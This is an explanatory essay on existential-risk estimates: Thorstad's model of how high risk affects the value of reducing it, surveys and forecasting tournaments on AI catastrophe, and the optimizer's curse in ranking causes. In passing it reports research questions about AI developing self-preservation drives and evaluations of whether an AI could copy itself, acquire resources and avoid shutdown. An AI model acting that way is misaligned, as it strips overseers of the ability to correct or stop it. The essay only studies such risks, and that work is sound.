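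This pattern makes sense if humanity survives only when safety research reaches a certain standard in time, and nobody knows how high that standard is. A researcher who puts the probability of catastrophe at 99% expects research to fall far short, and one who puts it at 0.1% expects it to reach the standard easily, so both think a little more progress is unlikely to change the outcome. Extra progress matters most to people who expect a close result. If uncertainty about the outcome follows a logistic distribution, a type of bell-shaped curve, each equal step of progress multiplies the odds of survival by the same factor. Here is what doubling those odds does from different starting points.

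| p(doom) before | p(doom) after | Percentage points saved |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98.0% | 1.0 |
| 90% | 81.8% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 33.3% | 16.7 |
| 20% | 11.1% | 8.9 |
| 2% | 1.0% | 1.0 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.05 |

Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 99% has about as much reason to fund this work as someone who puts it at 2%. At the low end, a higher estimate strengthens the case almost in proportion, so going from 0.1% to 2% makes the work about 20 times as valuable. But going from 50% to 99% makes it about one-seventeenth as valuable.

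With some other kinds of work, donors have more reason to give if their p(doom) is higher. A campaign for a worldwide ban, for example, might have a one-in-ten chance of succeeding and remove the danger completely if it did. It would lower a p(doom) of 99% to 89.1%, a drop of 9.9 points, but would lower a p(doom) of 20% to 18%, a drop of only two. A donor who uses Yudkowsky's estimate to argue for ordinary safety research, rather than for a ban, may be weakening her own case.

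### Thorstad's result

All of this assumes that the stakes are the same however dangerous the world is. Thorstad objects that humanity has less of a future to lose in a dangerous world. He discusses Nick Bostrom's estimate that Earth could support at least 10<sup>16</sup> future lives over the next billion years. Bostrom inferred that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. But those people will exist only if humanity also survives every later danger. At an existential risk of 1% per century, humanity would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving even another 100,000 years.

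In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad works this out with a simple model that he takes from Ord. Each century of human life has the same value, *v*. Each century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*, and extinction ends everything of value. Humanity gets through this century with probability 1 − *r*, through the next as well with probability (1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup>, and so on. Adding up the value of all these centuries gives

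value of the future = *v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup> + *v*(1 − *r*)<sup>3</sup> + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now suppose some work cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later centuries as they were. Getting through this century is worth *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for what follows, which comes to *v*/*r*. The work raises the chance of getting through by *f* × *r*. So

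gain = *f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*

and *r* has disappeared. Halving a 20% risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of reaching a future worth 5*v*. Halving a 2% risk adds one point to the chance of reaching a future worth 50*v*. Either way the gain is half a century's worth of human life.

When risk reduction is measured in percentage points, a higher estimate of the risk weakens the case for reducing it. Taking one point off a 20% risk gains 0.05*v*, while taking one point off a 2% risk gains 0.5*v*, ten times as much. Thorstad calls this a dialectical flip, because people who argue that the world is extremely dangerous may be helping those who want to spend the money on something else.

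He tried several more generous assumptions. If work done today could cut the risk by 10% in every future century, and the risk starts at 20%, the gain is still only five-ninths of *v*. Assuming that each century is more valuable than the last raises the gain further, but mostly for people who think the risk is low. If the value of a century grows with the square of the number of centuries from now, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 4.5*v* when the risk is 20% and nearly 50,000*v* when it is 0.2%.

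The result leaves rankings such as Ord's largely intact. If a single cause accounts for a risk *b* out of the total *r*, cutting *b* by a fraction *f* gains *f* × *v* × *b*/*r*, so the gain is proportional to the cause's share of the total. On Ord's figures AI makes up 60% of the total and climate change 0.6%, so the same proportional cut is still worth a hundred times as much for AI.

The comparison with causes such as malaria changes much more. In the biosecurity calculation, saving a year of life cost 12.5 cents at best. When Thorstad sets total risk at 20% per century and counts only a cut in this century's biological risk, it costs $250. He uses a figure of about $100 for the best global health charities, so a cause that looked hundreds of times better than malaria nets now looks somewhat worse.

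Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk may still be valuable and argues only against its having astronomical value. A century with ten billion people alive contains 10<sup>12</sup> years of life. On Ord's figures, removing 1% of the AI risk would gain six billion of those years, worth up to $600 billion at $100 each. Whether AI safety beats malaria nets in Thorstad's model depends on whether anyone can remove 1% of the risk for less than that sum. That is a matter of tractability, which p(doom) doesn't measure.

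### If the danger is temporary

The simple model has the risk continue at the same level for ever. Many people who think existential risk is high reject that assumption. They believe humanity is passing through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a time of perils, after which the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there. If the danger lasts for *N* centuries and the safe future afterwards is worth *V*, then cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* gains approximately

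*f* × *r* × (1 − *r*)<sup>*N* − 1</sup> × *V*

The first two terms give the improvement in this century's chance of survival, and the third is the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries. A 10% cut in a risk of 20% per century is worth about 160*v* if the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then drops to 0.01% per century. The value falls to about 0.1*v*, as in the simple model, if the danger lasts fifty centuries instead.

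Thorstad compares the two situations to a person who faces a 20% chance of dying each day, either for one weekend or for a whole year. It makes sense to spend heavily on surviving the weekend. Someone facing the year will almost certainly die whatever she does, so she would do better to enjoy the time she has.

Even here, a higher risk strengthens the case only up to a point. For a given proportional cut in risk, the formula's value is largest when *r* equals 1/*N*. If only this century is dangerous, a higher risk always strengthens the case. With two dangerous centuries, the case is strongest at a risk of 50% per century, and with ten, at 10%.

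Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass so quickly. People worry about existential risk because technology has become so destructive, and future technology will probably be even more powerful. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds that they say little about how this would reduce risk so far and so fast. He takes Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model more seriously. In that model, richer societies spend more on safety and drive the risk towards zero, but the source of danger is consumption, whereas most pessimists blame technologies such as AI and engineered diseases. Thorstad (2022) also argues, in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, that settling other planets wouldn't be enough. It would protect humanity well against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but these natural risks are a tiny part of Ord's total.

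The most important reply to Thorstad in the case of AI is that a superintelligence that shared human values might protect people from every other danger, so the perils could end within decades. He mentions this possibility in a footnote but sets it aside, saying that it raises too many questions to settle in one paper. Many people who prioritise AI do so partly because they expect the technology either to destroy humanity or to make it safe, so his strongest arguments are about a future they don't expect.

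Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, argues that even a modest chance that risk will fall close to zero is enough to make reducing it now very valuable, because the future would then be so large. On Thorstad's own figures, a 10% cut in risk is worth 0.1*v* if the risk stays at 20% for ever, and 160*v* in the two-century version. For a donor who gives the first a 90% chance and the second a 10% chance, the cut is worth about 16*v* on average. Even a 1 in 1,600 chance of the two-century version would double the 0.1*v*.

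*Extinction risk and longtermism* defends a similar position by quoting Beckstead, who thought it overconfident to be nearly sure either that humanity will survive for a billion years or that it won't. It adds that even a constant risk might be much lower than people assume. In the simple model, if the constant risk is lower, removing one percentage point of risk is more valuable, but cutting risk by a given proportion has the same value. This second reply therefore helps only if the work removes a fixed number of percentage points.

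The appeal to a modest chance of a very long, safe future is arithmetically sound, and it defeats the claim that high risk today makes existential risk work unimportant. But the donor now has to believe more. A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's essay pointed out that the original case required only dangerous technology and a large future, whereas the revised one also requires a technology that can remove nearly all other risk. Another commenter distrusted the enormous payoffs because, in ordinary life, the bigger the reward someone offers, the less likely it usually is to arrive. If the probability of a safe future falls as fast as its size grows, multiplying the two no longer gives an astronomical number. Bentham's Bulldog answers that any real doubt about whether the probability falls that fast makes the number astronomical again. Most of the value now comes from the probability that a very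 long, safe future is possible, and there is even less evidence for that probability than for p(doom).

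## How far do estimates of AI catastrophe differ, and can they be checked?

Estimates of p(doom) from well-known people in AI differ by a factor of about ten thousand. On Grey and Segerie's list, Yann LeCun's is below 0.01% and Roman Yampolskiy's is 99.9%. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton gives 10–20%, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei 10–25%, and the safety researcher Paul Christiano 46%. People tend to repeat striking figures more than dull ones, so a list of famous estimates may be a poor guide to what most researchers think. Several organisations have tried to find out by putting the same questions to larger groups.

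### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that polled AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 results, from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers wrote to about 20,000 researchers and offered payment, and about 15% took part. The organisers described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people's feelings about extinction wouldn't affect whether they replied.

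Each respondent saw one of three versions of the extinction question. The first asked about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment at any date, and the median answer was 5%. The second added a limit of 100 years, and the median was also 5%. The third counted only catastrophes caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. The third version covers only some of the catastrophes in the first, so its probability should be no higher, yet its median was twice as high. Different people answered each version, so no individual was inconsistent, but the difference suggests that the answers are rough.

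Critics suspected that worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts checked this by looking only at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate was also 5%, which is good evidence that people with a special interest in AI risk aren't responsible for the result. But many of the estimates come from people who had, at most, discussed the subject a few times. AI Impacts calls the forecasts rough estimates and thinks one of their main uses is to refute the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried. They do that well, though there seems to be no similar survey of climate scientists to compare them with.

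Other groups give very different answers. Organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked the audience nearly the same question beforehand, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median answer of about 50%. People who attend such events are presumably more worried than most. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. These models learned from human writing, probably including reports of earlier surveys, so their answers add little independent evidence.

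A survey from University College London seems to contradict all of this. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the team asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI and sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Only about 3% named existential risk. Malicious use came first at 11%, followed by misuse at 10% and misinformation at 9%.

That 3% is a share of people and doesn't directly measure how likely they think extinction is. A researcher might put extinction at 5% and mass unemployment at 80%, and say that unemployment worries her most. She would be in the 97%, although her estimate of extinction matches the AI Impacts median. Someone else might give extinction a 0.5% chance and name it anyway because so much is at stake. Karanam says that the answers are valuable for what they show about researchers' concerns, not as predictions.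 The article's subtitle goes too far in suggesting that researchers aren't concerned about existential risk, because the question asked only for their greatest worry.

Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, didn't collect probability estimates either. Field emailed 1,090 people and asked them to rate their agreement with nine statements. Of those who replied, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought such risks were generally overstated. The answers fell into two clusters. Some experts see AI as a controllable tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves, while others see future AI as an agent that will develop its own drives, including self-preservation.

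Field also found that 63% of the experts knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. Experts who knew more about it were less likely to call the risks overstated. Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they haven't read the arguments. That may be true, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. When Field gave participants short passages about AI risk, their views hardly changed.

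### A tournament that changed few minds

The AI Impacts survey took about 15 minutes to complete. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a much longer exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were specialists in AI, nuclear war and other dangers, and *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. They explained their reasoning in writing, argued in teams and could earn money by persuading others and by predicting what others would say.

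These were some of the median estimates:

| Median chance of human extinction | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AI, according to AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| From AI, according to superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| From nuclear war, according to superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |

The AI experts' estimate is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but only 8 times for 2100. The date also changes how causes rank. On the superforecasters' figures, nuclear war is 10 times as likely as AI to cause extinction by 2030, but AI is about 5 times as likely as nuclear war to do so by 2100.

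Estimates differ even on which dangers are more likely. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that superforecasters thought nuclear war about seven times as likely as engineered diseases to cause extinction by 2100. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord rated engineered diseases about 30 times as likely as nuclear war to cause existential catastrophe. That category is broader than extinction, but this probably can't explain the whole difference.

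Medians hide most of the disagreement. titotal found that individual AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within the next few years ran from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. For extinction by 2100, the highest superforecaster's estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest, excluding answers of zero. A few extreme answers can produce ranges that wide, but even the middle 90% of non-zero answers from experts and superforecasters together ran from about one in a million to 37%.

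One of titotal's explanations for the range is that probabilities have no natural lower limit. Someone who doesn't know the population of Tanzania can still be fairly sure that it lies between ten thousand and a billion, which limits how wrong a guess can be. Nothing similar stops a guess about extinction from being a million times too low or too high. Some of the range also makes no difference to decisions. Someone who estimates one in a billion and someone who estimates one in a trillion would both advise a donor to ignore the danger, whereas the difference between 0.38% and 3% could change how she spends her money.

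Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that in four months of discussion neither side materially changed the other's views, despite the incentives. They suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, since nobody would soon show them to be wrong about 2100. The people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. They also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

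Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement also blamed the format. They argued in comment threads with about a dozen mostly anonymous teammates. One recalled that replies often took more than a week, and by then he had forgotten his own reasoning. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Among the experts, 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Some of the gap between the groups' estimates may therefore reflect who joined each group rather than what they knew about AI.

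### Eight weeks of arguing about AI

A smaller study in April and May 2023, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, dealt with some of these problems. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Both groups spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking, including on video calls, to find out why they disagreed. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the worried participants a median of 31.

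The study asked two groups, one sceptical and one worried about AI risk, to estimate the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. It defined this as extinction, or a collapse in which the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. This definition is narrower than most because it leaves out a future in which people are numerous and prosperous but permanently powerless. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% during the study, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

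Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so these sceptics, at least, knew the case for AI risk and still disagreed. This limits how much of the disagreement Field's explanation can account for.

Both the worried group and the sceptics gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years and included other disasters, such as AI halving the population or making people's lives miserable, the worried group put the probability at 40% and the sceptics put it at 30%.

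Many members of the group with the 0.12% estimate thought their own estimates were worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". A donor who hears only "20%" and "0.12%" could easily think that this group considers AI harmless.

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer should, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The study illustrates a fairly informative question with a sceptic who starts at 1% and would move to about 3.4% if the answer were yes and 0.4% if it were no. Those changes are proportionally large,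 but even a yes would leave her far below 20%.

Much of the disagreement came from the two groups' starting assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which makes the sudden end of humanity unlikely. The worried group thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. Neither starting point comes from evidence about AI, so a donor who prefers one group's estimate is also choosing which part of history AI most resembles.

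### How the question can change the answer

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, and titotal quotes the results. Asked for percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, members of the same sample first read examples of unlikely events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their estimates as "1 in X". In this format, the medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which is 600,000 times lower than the first estimate for AI.

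titotal's explanation is *anchoring*, the tendency for an uncertain guess to stay close to whatever number a person has just seen or thought of. Talk of "1 in X" brings lotteries and lightning to mind, whereas percentages suggest numbers between 1 and 100. Either format could distort the answer, and at least one of them must have produced answers that were wrong by a huge factor. The experiment can't separate the effect of the format from that of the examples. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, a commenter proposed a further test, which would give people mostly rare events as examples with percentages and common ones with "1 in X".

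Whether experts are as easily influenced matters more. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be smaller for them, because most had considered views before the tournament and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The person he was answering wanted the test repeated on experts, and pointed out that even an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would be very large. AI Impacts argues that its own results are fairly safe, since a researcher whose real guess was one in a million would be more likely to type 0 or 1 than 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it is unlikely that all of them meant a tiny number. This reasonably supports the claim that many researchers see a substantial risk. It gives less support to any particular figure, because people who have never worked out a probability may choose a round number that feels suitably small.

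### Past cases, theories and track records

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that such estimates should play no part in public policy. A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by pointing to similar past cases, calculating from a trusted theory, or showing a record of good forecasts. They argue that none of these works for AI catastrophe.

Forecasters who use past cases have to choose a *reference class*, the set of events they treat as similar. For car insurance, different choices might change an estimate by 20% or so. The choice is harder for political events. Greece leaving the euro would have been unprecedented, but a forecaster could still compare it with other failed negotiations or forced changes of currency. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether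 anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it, which are the main things in doubt.

Even thousands of past cases may not be enough to estimate the chance of extinction reliably. titotal took a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which the number of deaths followed a clear statistical pattern, and extended that pattern to an attack that would kill everyone. This gave a 3 in a billion chance of extinction within 50 years. titotal advises against taking the figure seriously, because the largest attacks in the data are only about a thousand times the size of the smallest, and the calculation extends the pattern by another factor of ten million. A slight departure from the pattern could make the estimate a thousand times smaller.

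Forecasters can manage without many past cases if they have a good theory. In a Sherlock Holmes story that Narayanan and Kapoor use as an example, Holmes can put his chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon, one by one, for a hidden jewel. Among existential risks, only asteroid impacts can be modelled nearly this well. Some forecasters have tried to build a similar model for AI, for instance by assuming that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a human brain. But that assumption is uncertain, and a model of when AI will arrive doesn't show whether people will be able to control it.

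The remaining option is to trust forecasters who have been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor think that skill at predicting elections shows little about skill at predicting AI catastrophe, and that a forecaster's record can't show whether they exaggerate rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. She would overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this affects only one forecast in a hundred, and it barely worsens her score because the event almost never happens. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would have the better score.

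That calculation has the two forecasters predicting different events, so luck can easily hide the difference between them. If they predicted the same events, around 100,000 forecasts would probably be enough to tell them apart, though nobody makes that many either. The argument applies best to very small risks. A forecaster who kept saying 20% about events that happen one time in a thousand would look bad after a few dozen forecasts. The problem is therefore mainly for claims like Neel Nanda's, that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing extinction, because a forecaster's good record can't rule out that their 1% should have been one in a million.

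Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Some common scoring methods impose an unlimited penalty on a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to choose an estimate near the top of her range.

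### What the replies establish

The Metaculus employee who answered Narayanan and Kapoor thinks numbers are useful even when nobody can verify them, because words are vaguer. For example, 23 NATO officers differed widely on what phrases such as "highly likely" meant. People can also watch a forecast change. Metaculus put the chance of Russia invading Ukraine before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before Russia invaded, when some newspapers were still saying that it wouldn't happen.

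The Ukraine example shows that forecasts of unusual events can be informative, but forecasters could check those forecasts within months. They get no such feedback on a question about 2100, so the example doesn't answer the objection about track records.

Another of the employee's examples shows an advantage of numbers, though by accident. In it, someone puts the chance of AI catastrophe at one in a million and would raise it to one in a thousand after an AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. This person gives such an attack a 1% chance. But

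P(catastrophe) ≥ 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

so the original estimate should have been at least one in 100,000, ten times higher than stated. Someone who had said only "extremely unlikely" could have held the same inconsistent beliefs without anyone noticing.

The employee also suggests watching who is right about AI in the short run, and paying less attention to people who are repeatedly surprised by its progress. The tournament's organisers have begun to test this. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports no significant correlation between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

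Superforecasters and experts in the relevant field were also about equally accurate overall, so the results so far don't support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that anyone who trusts these estimates at all should prefer the superforecasters'. They based that view on past research in which superforecasters did better than specialists. Individual members of both groups did worse than a simple extrapolation of current trends, partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly.

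The experts predicted AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters, but both groups expected it to be slower than it was. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other tests of AI ability, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, expecting machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they did.

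The AI results are some evidence that the experts' higher estimates of catastrophe are also better, since one reason for the sceptics' low estimates was that they expected slow progress. But the results come from only four related questions, so one mistake about the speed of progress could explain all of them. The experts' forecasts of test scores also provide little evidence about whether people will be able to control a more capable system.

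Superforecasters have since raised their expectations of AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected that by 2028 AI would complete software tasks that take an expert eight hours, with an 80% success rate. The median expert expected this by 2030. Anyone whose low p(doom) depended on AI improving slowly ought to have raised it by now. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, which should allow a better test of whether accuracy over several years is correlated with any particular view of the long-term risk.

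The unreliability of these estimates is as much a problem for people who are confident that the risk is low, as one of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers objected. Narayanan and Kapoor scrutinise high estimates more closely because people were using them to argue for limiting others' freedom. That is a defensible rule for governments, but it doesn't help a donor choosing between AI safety and malaria nets, who could make a serious mistake by assuming too low a risk.

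Averaging the estimates doesn't avoid the problem either, because the result depends on the type of average. The final medians in the eight-week study were 0.12% and 20%. Their ordinary average is about 10%, while their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 1.5%. Both methods are in common use, but the first gives a probability more than six times as high as the second.

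## Why does ranking causes by uncertain estimates favour overestimates?

When estimates are uncertain, some dangers will look worse than they are and others less bad. A donor who funds work on the top-ranked danger will tend to pick one that looks worse than it is, because an estimate is more likely to be at the top if it is too high. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to disappoint them, even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero.

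Suppose two charities each really save 100 lives per million dollars. An evaluator's estimate for each is equally likely to be 80 or 120, so neither estimate is biased. She picks the charity with the higher estimate. At least one charity scores 120 in three of the four equally likely results, and both score 80 in the other. The estimate for the charity she picks is therefore, on average,

(120 + 120 + 120 + 80) ÷ 4 = 110

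which is 10 lives too many. If the two estimates shared the same error, so that both were 80 or both were 120, the average would be 100 and the problem would disappear.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof that unbiased estimates always have this effect or none at all. The option she chooses has an estimate at least as high as that of the option that is really best, and its true value is no higher. So

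estimate of chosen − true value of chosen ≥ estimate of best − true value of best

The right-hand side averages zero because the estimates are unbiased, so the left-hand side can't average less than zero.

The size of the effect depends on the number of options and the size of the errors. The *standard deviation* measures the typical size of an error; if errors follow a bell curve, about 68% of them are smaller than one standard deviation. When ten equally good options have independent errors of this kind, the highest estimate is too high by 1.54 standard deviations on average. With two options, it is too high by 0.56.

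Real differences between the options reduce the effect, though by less than Smith and Winkler first calculated. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, they originally put the average disappointment at 0.22 standard deviations, then corrected it to 0.54 after a reader noticed the error (Smith and Winkler, 2007).

In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician who had worked independently on the same problem stresses that the curse makes people too optimistic about what they have chosen. It doesn't necessarily make the choice a bad one. The evaluator in the example loses nothing by choosing the charity with the higher estimate, because the two charities are equally good.

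Picking the highest estimate can lead to a worse choice when some estimates are much rougher than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal simulated 30 charities, half of them well studied and half speculative. The speculative ones were no better on average, but the errors in their estimates, in both directions, were four times as large. The highest estimate belonged to a speculative charity 93% of the time, because large overestimates pushed some of them to the top of the ranking. Choosing the highest estimate among only the well-studied charities saved nearly twice as many lives.

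### A hundred imaginary threats

In that simulation the errors were at most a few times larger than the real differences between charities. Errors in estimates of extinction risk could be far larger, and *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026) tries to work out how they would affect a ranking. In its first example, threat A has a 0.25% chance of causing extinction, but a forecaster estimates 2%. Threat B has a 1% chance, and the forecaster estimates 1.1%. A therefore appears to be the greater danger, although B is four times as likely to cause extinction.

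The full model works as follows.

1. The computer draws a true probability of extinction for each threat from a *power law*, a pattern in which small cases greatly outnumber large ones. The lowest possible value is 1 in 10 million, and the exponent, which controls how quickly large values become rare, is 2. With these settings a tenth of threats are above 1 in a million, a hundredth are above 1 in 100,000, and so on.
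2. It multiplies each true probability by a random error. The standard deviation is two orders of magnitude, so about 68% of estimates are within a factor of 100 of the truth. Overestimates and underestimates are equally likely, and any estimate above 100% becomes 100%.
3. It does this for 100 threats and picks the one with the highest estimate.
4. It repeats the whole process several thousand times.

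The top threat's estimate was too high by a median factor of about 60,000. In one run, the top threat had an estimated 6.64% chance of causing extinction and a true chance of 0.00002%.

titotal based the size of the errors on how widely forecasters disagree, and set the lowest probability so that the top estimates would come out at a few per cent, much like published ones. Neither choice is certain, so the post varies the settings one at a time.

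Examining more threats makes the overestimate larger because it gives more chances for a very large error. The median overestimate was a factor of about 1,000 with 10 threats and about a million with 1,000 threats. The actual danger of the top-ranked threat rose only slightly, so most of the apparent benefit of searching more widely came from estimation error.

The size of the errors matters even more. Each additional order of magnitude in their standard deviation multiplied the overestimate by roughly 100. Reducing the standard deviation from three orders of magnitude to two barely helped the forecaster find dangerous threats, but reducing it from two to one led the forecaster to rank first a threat that was really about ten times as dangerous.

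Raising the exponent from 2 to 4 changed little. Lowering it to 1.5 noticeably reduced the overestimate, because the most dangerous threats were then further ahead of the rest and errors were less likely to reverse the order.

A general bias towards optimism didn't solve the problem either. Forecasters who underestimated every threat by an average factor of 1,000 still overestimated the top one by about a factor of ten. The curse disappeared only when titotal combined several favourable settings, such as few threats, small errors and a strong bias against predicting doom. Combining unfavourable settings produced an overestimate by a factor of a trillion.

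One run compared 50 "grounded" threats, whose estimates had errors of one order of magnitude, with 50 "speculative" threats, whose estimates had errors of two orders of magnitude. The true probabilities for both groups came from the same power law. In the median case, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one but was actually a quarter as dangerous.

Toby Ord's estimate for AI is 100 times his estimate for nuclear war. titotal points out that this ratio is smaller than 175, so someone who thinks the AI estimate is much less certain than the nuclear one could reasonably conclude that nuclear war is the greater danger. But titotal doesn't claim that Ord should reverse his ranking.

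### Shrinking an estimate towards a prior

The standard correction is to combine the estimate with a *prior*, a view of what is plausible before seeing the estimate. The charity evaluator GiveWell explained the idea with restaurant ratings in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). Most people would trust an average of 4.75 stars from 200 reviews over 5 stars from three.

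BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, dealt with this by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer's real ones, each giving the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores

(3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) ÷ 13 = 3.97

and one with a hundred scores 4.88. The more evidence there is for a high score, the less the correction lowers it.

Estimates of a cause's value don't come with a number of reviews, so the size of their likely error has to do the same job. If the prior and the errors both follow bell curves, then

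corrected estimate = *w* × estimate + (1 − *w*) × centre of the prior

*w* = 1 ÷ (1 + (error ÷ spread)<sup>2</sup>)

where the error and the spread of the prior are both standard deviations. In titotal's charity simulation the true effects were centred on zero, with a spread of 100 lives. The well-studied charities had errors of 50 lives, so their estimates get a weight of 0.8, and an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200. The speculative charities had errors of 200, so they get a weight of 0.2, and the same estimate becomes 50. With this correction, choosing the highest estimate saved more lives than any other strategy titotal tried.

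### Ten per cent against a tenth of a per cent

Estimates of the probability of a catastrophe can be wrong by factors of 10 or 100, so it makes more sense to apply the formula to their logarithms. In log<sub>10</sub> units, 10% is −1, 0.1% is −3 and 1 in 100,000 is −5, so an error of 1 is a factor of 10.

Suppose a donor is comparing a speculative cause, with an estimated risk of 10% and an error of two orders of magnitude, with a grounded cause, with an estimated risk of 0.1% and an error of one order of magnitude. The risk estimates are Ord's for AI and nuclear war, but the errors are invented. Her prior for both risks is centred on 1 in 100,000 with a spread of one order of magnitude, which means she starts out thinking there is about a 68% chance that such a risk is between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000.

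The speculative estimate gets a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + 2<sup>2</sup>) = 0.2 and the grounded one a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + 1<sup>2</sup>) = 0.5. The corrected figures are

speculative: 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × (−5) = −4.2, or about 0.006%

grounded: 0.5 × (−3) + 0.5 × (−5) = −4, or 0.01%

The order has reversed. The cause that looked 100 times as dangerous now looks somewhat less dangerous than the other.

But these corrected figures are medians, so the donor thinks each true risk is as likely to be above its figure as below it. The possible values above are much further away in percentage points. A risk ten times higher than 0.01% is 0.09 points higher, while a risk ten times lower is only 0.009 points lower. The mean is therefore higher than the median, especially for the cause she is less certain about.

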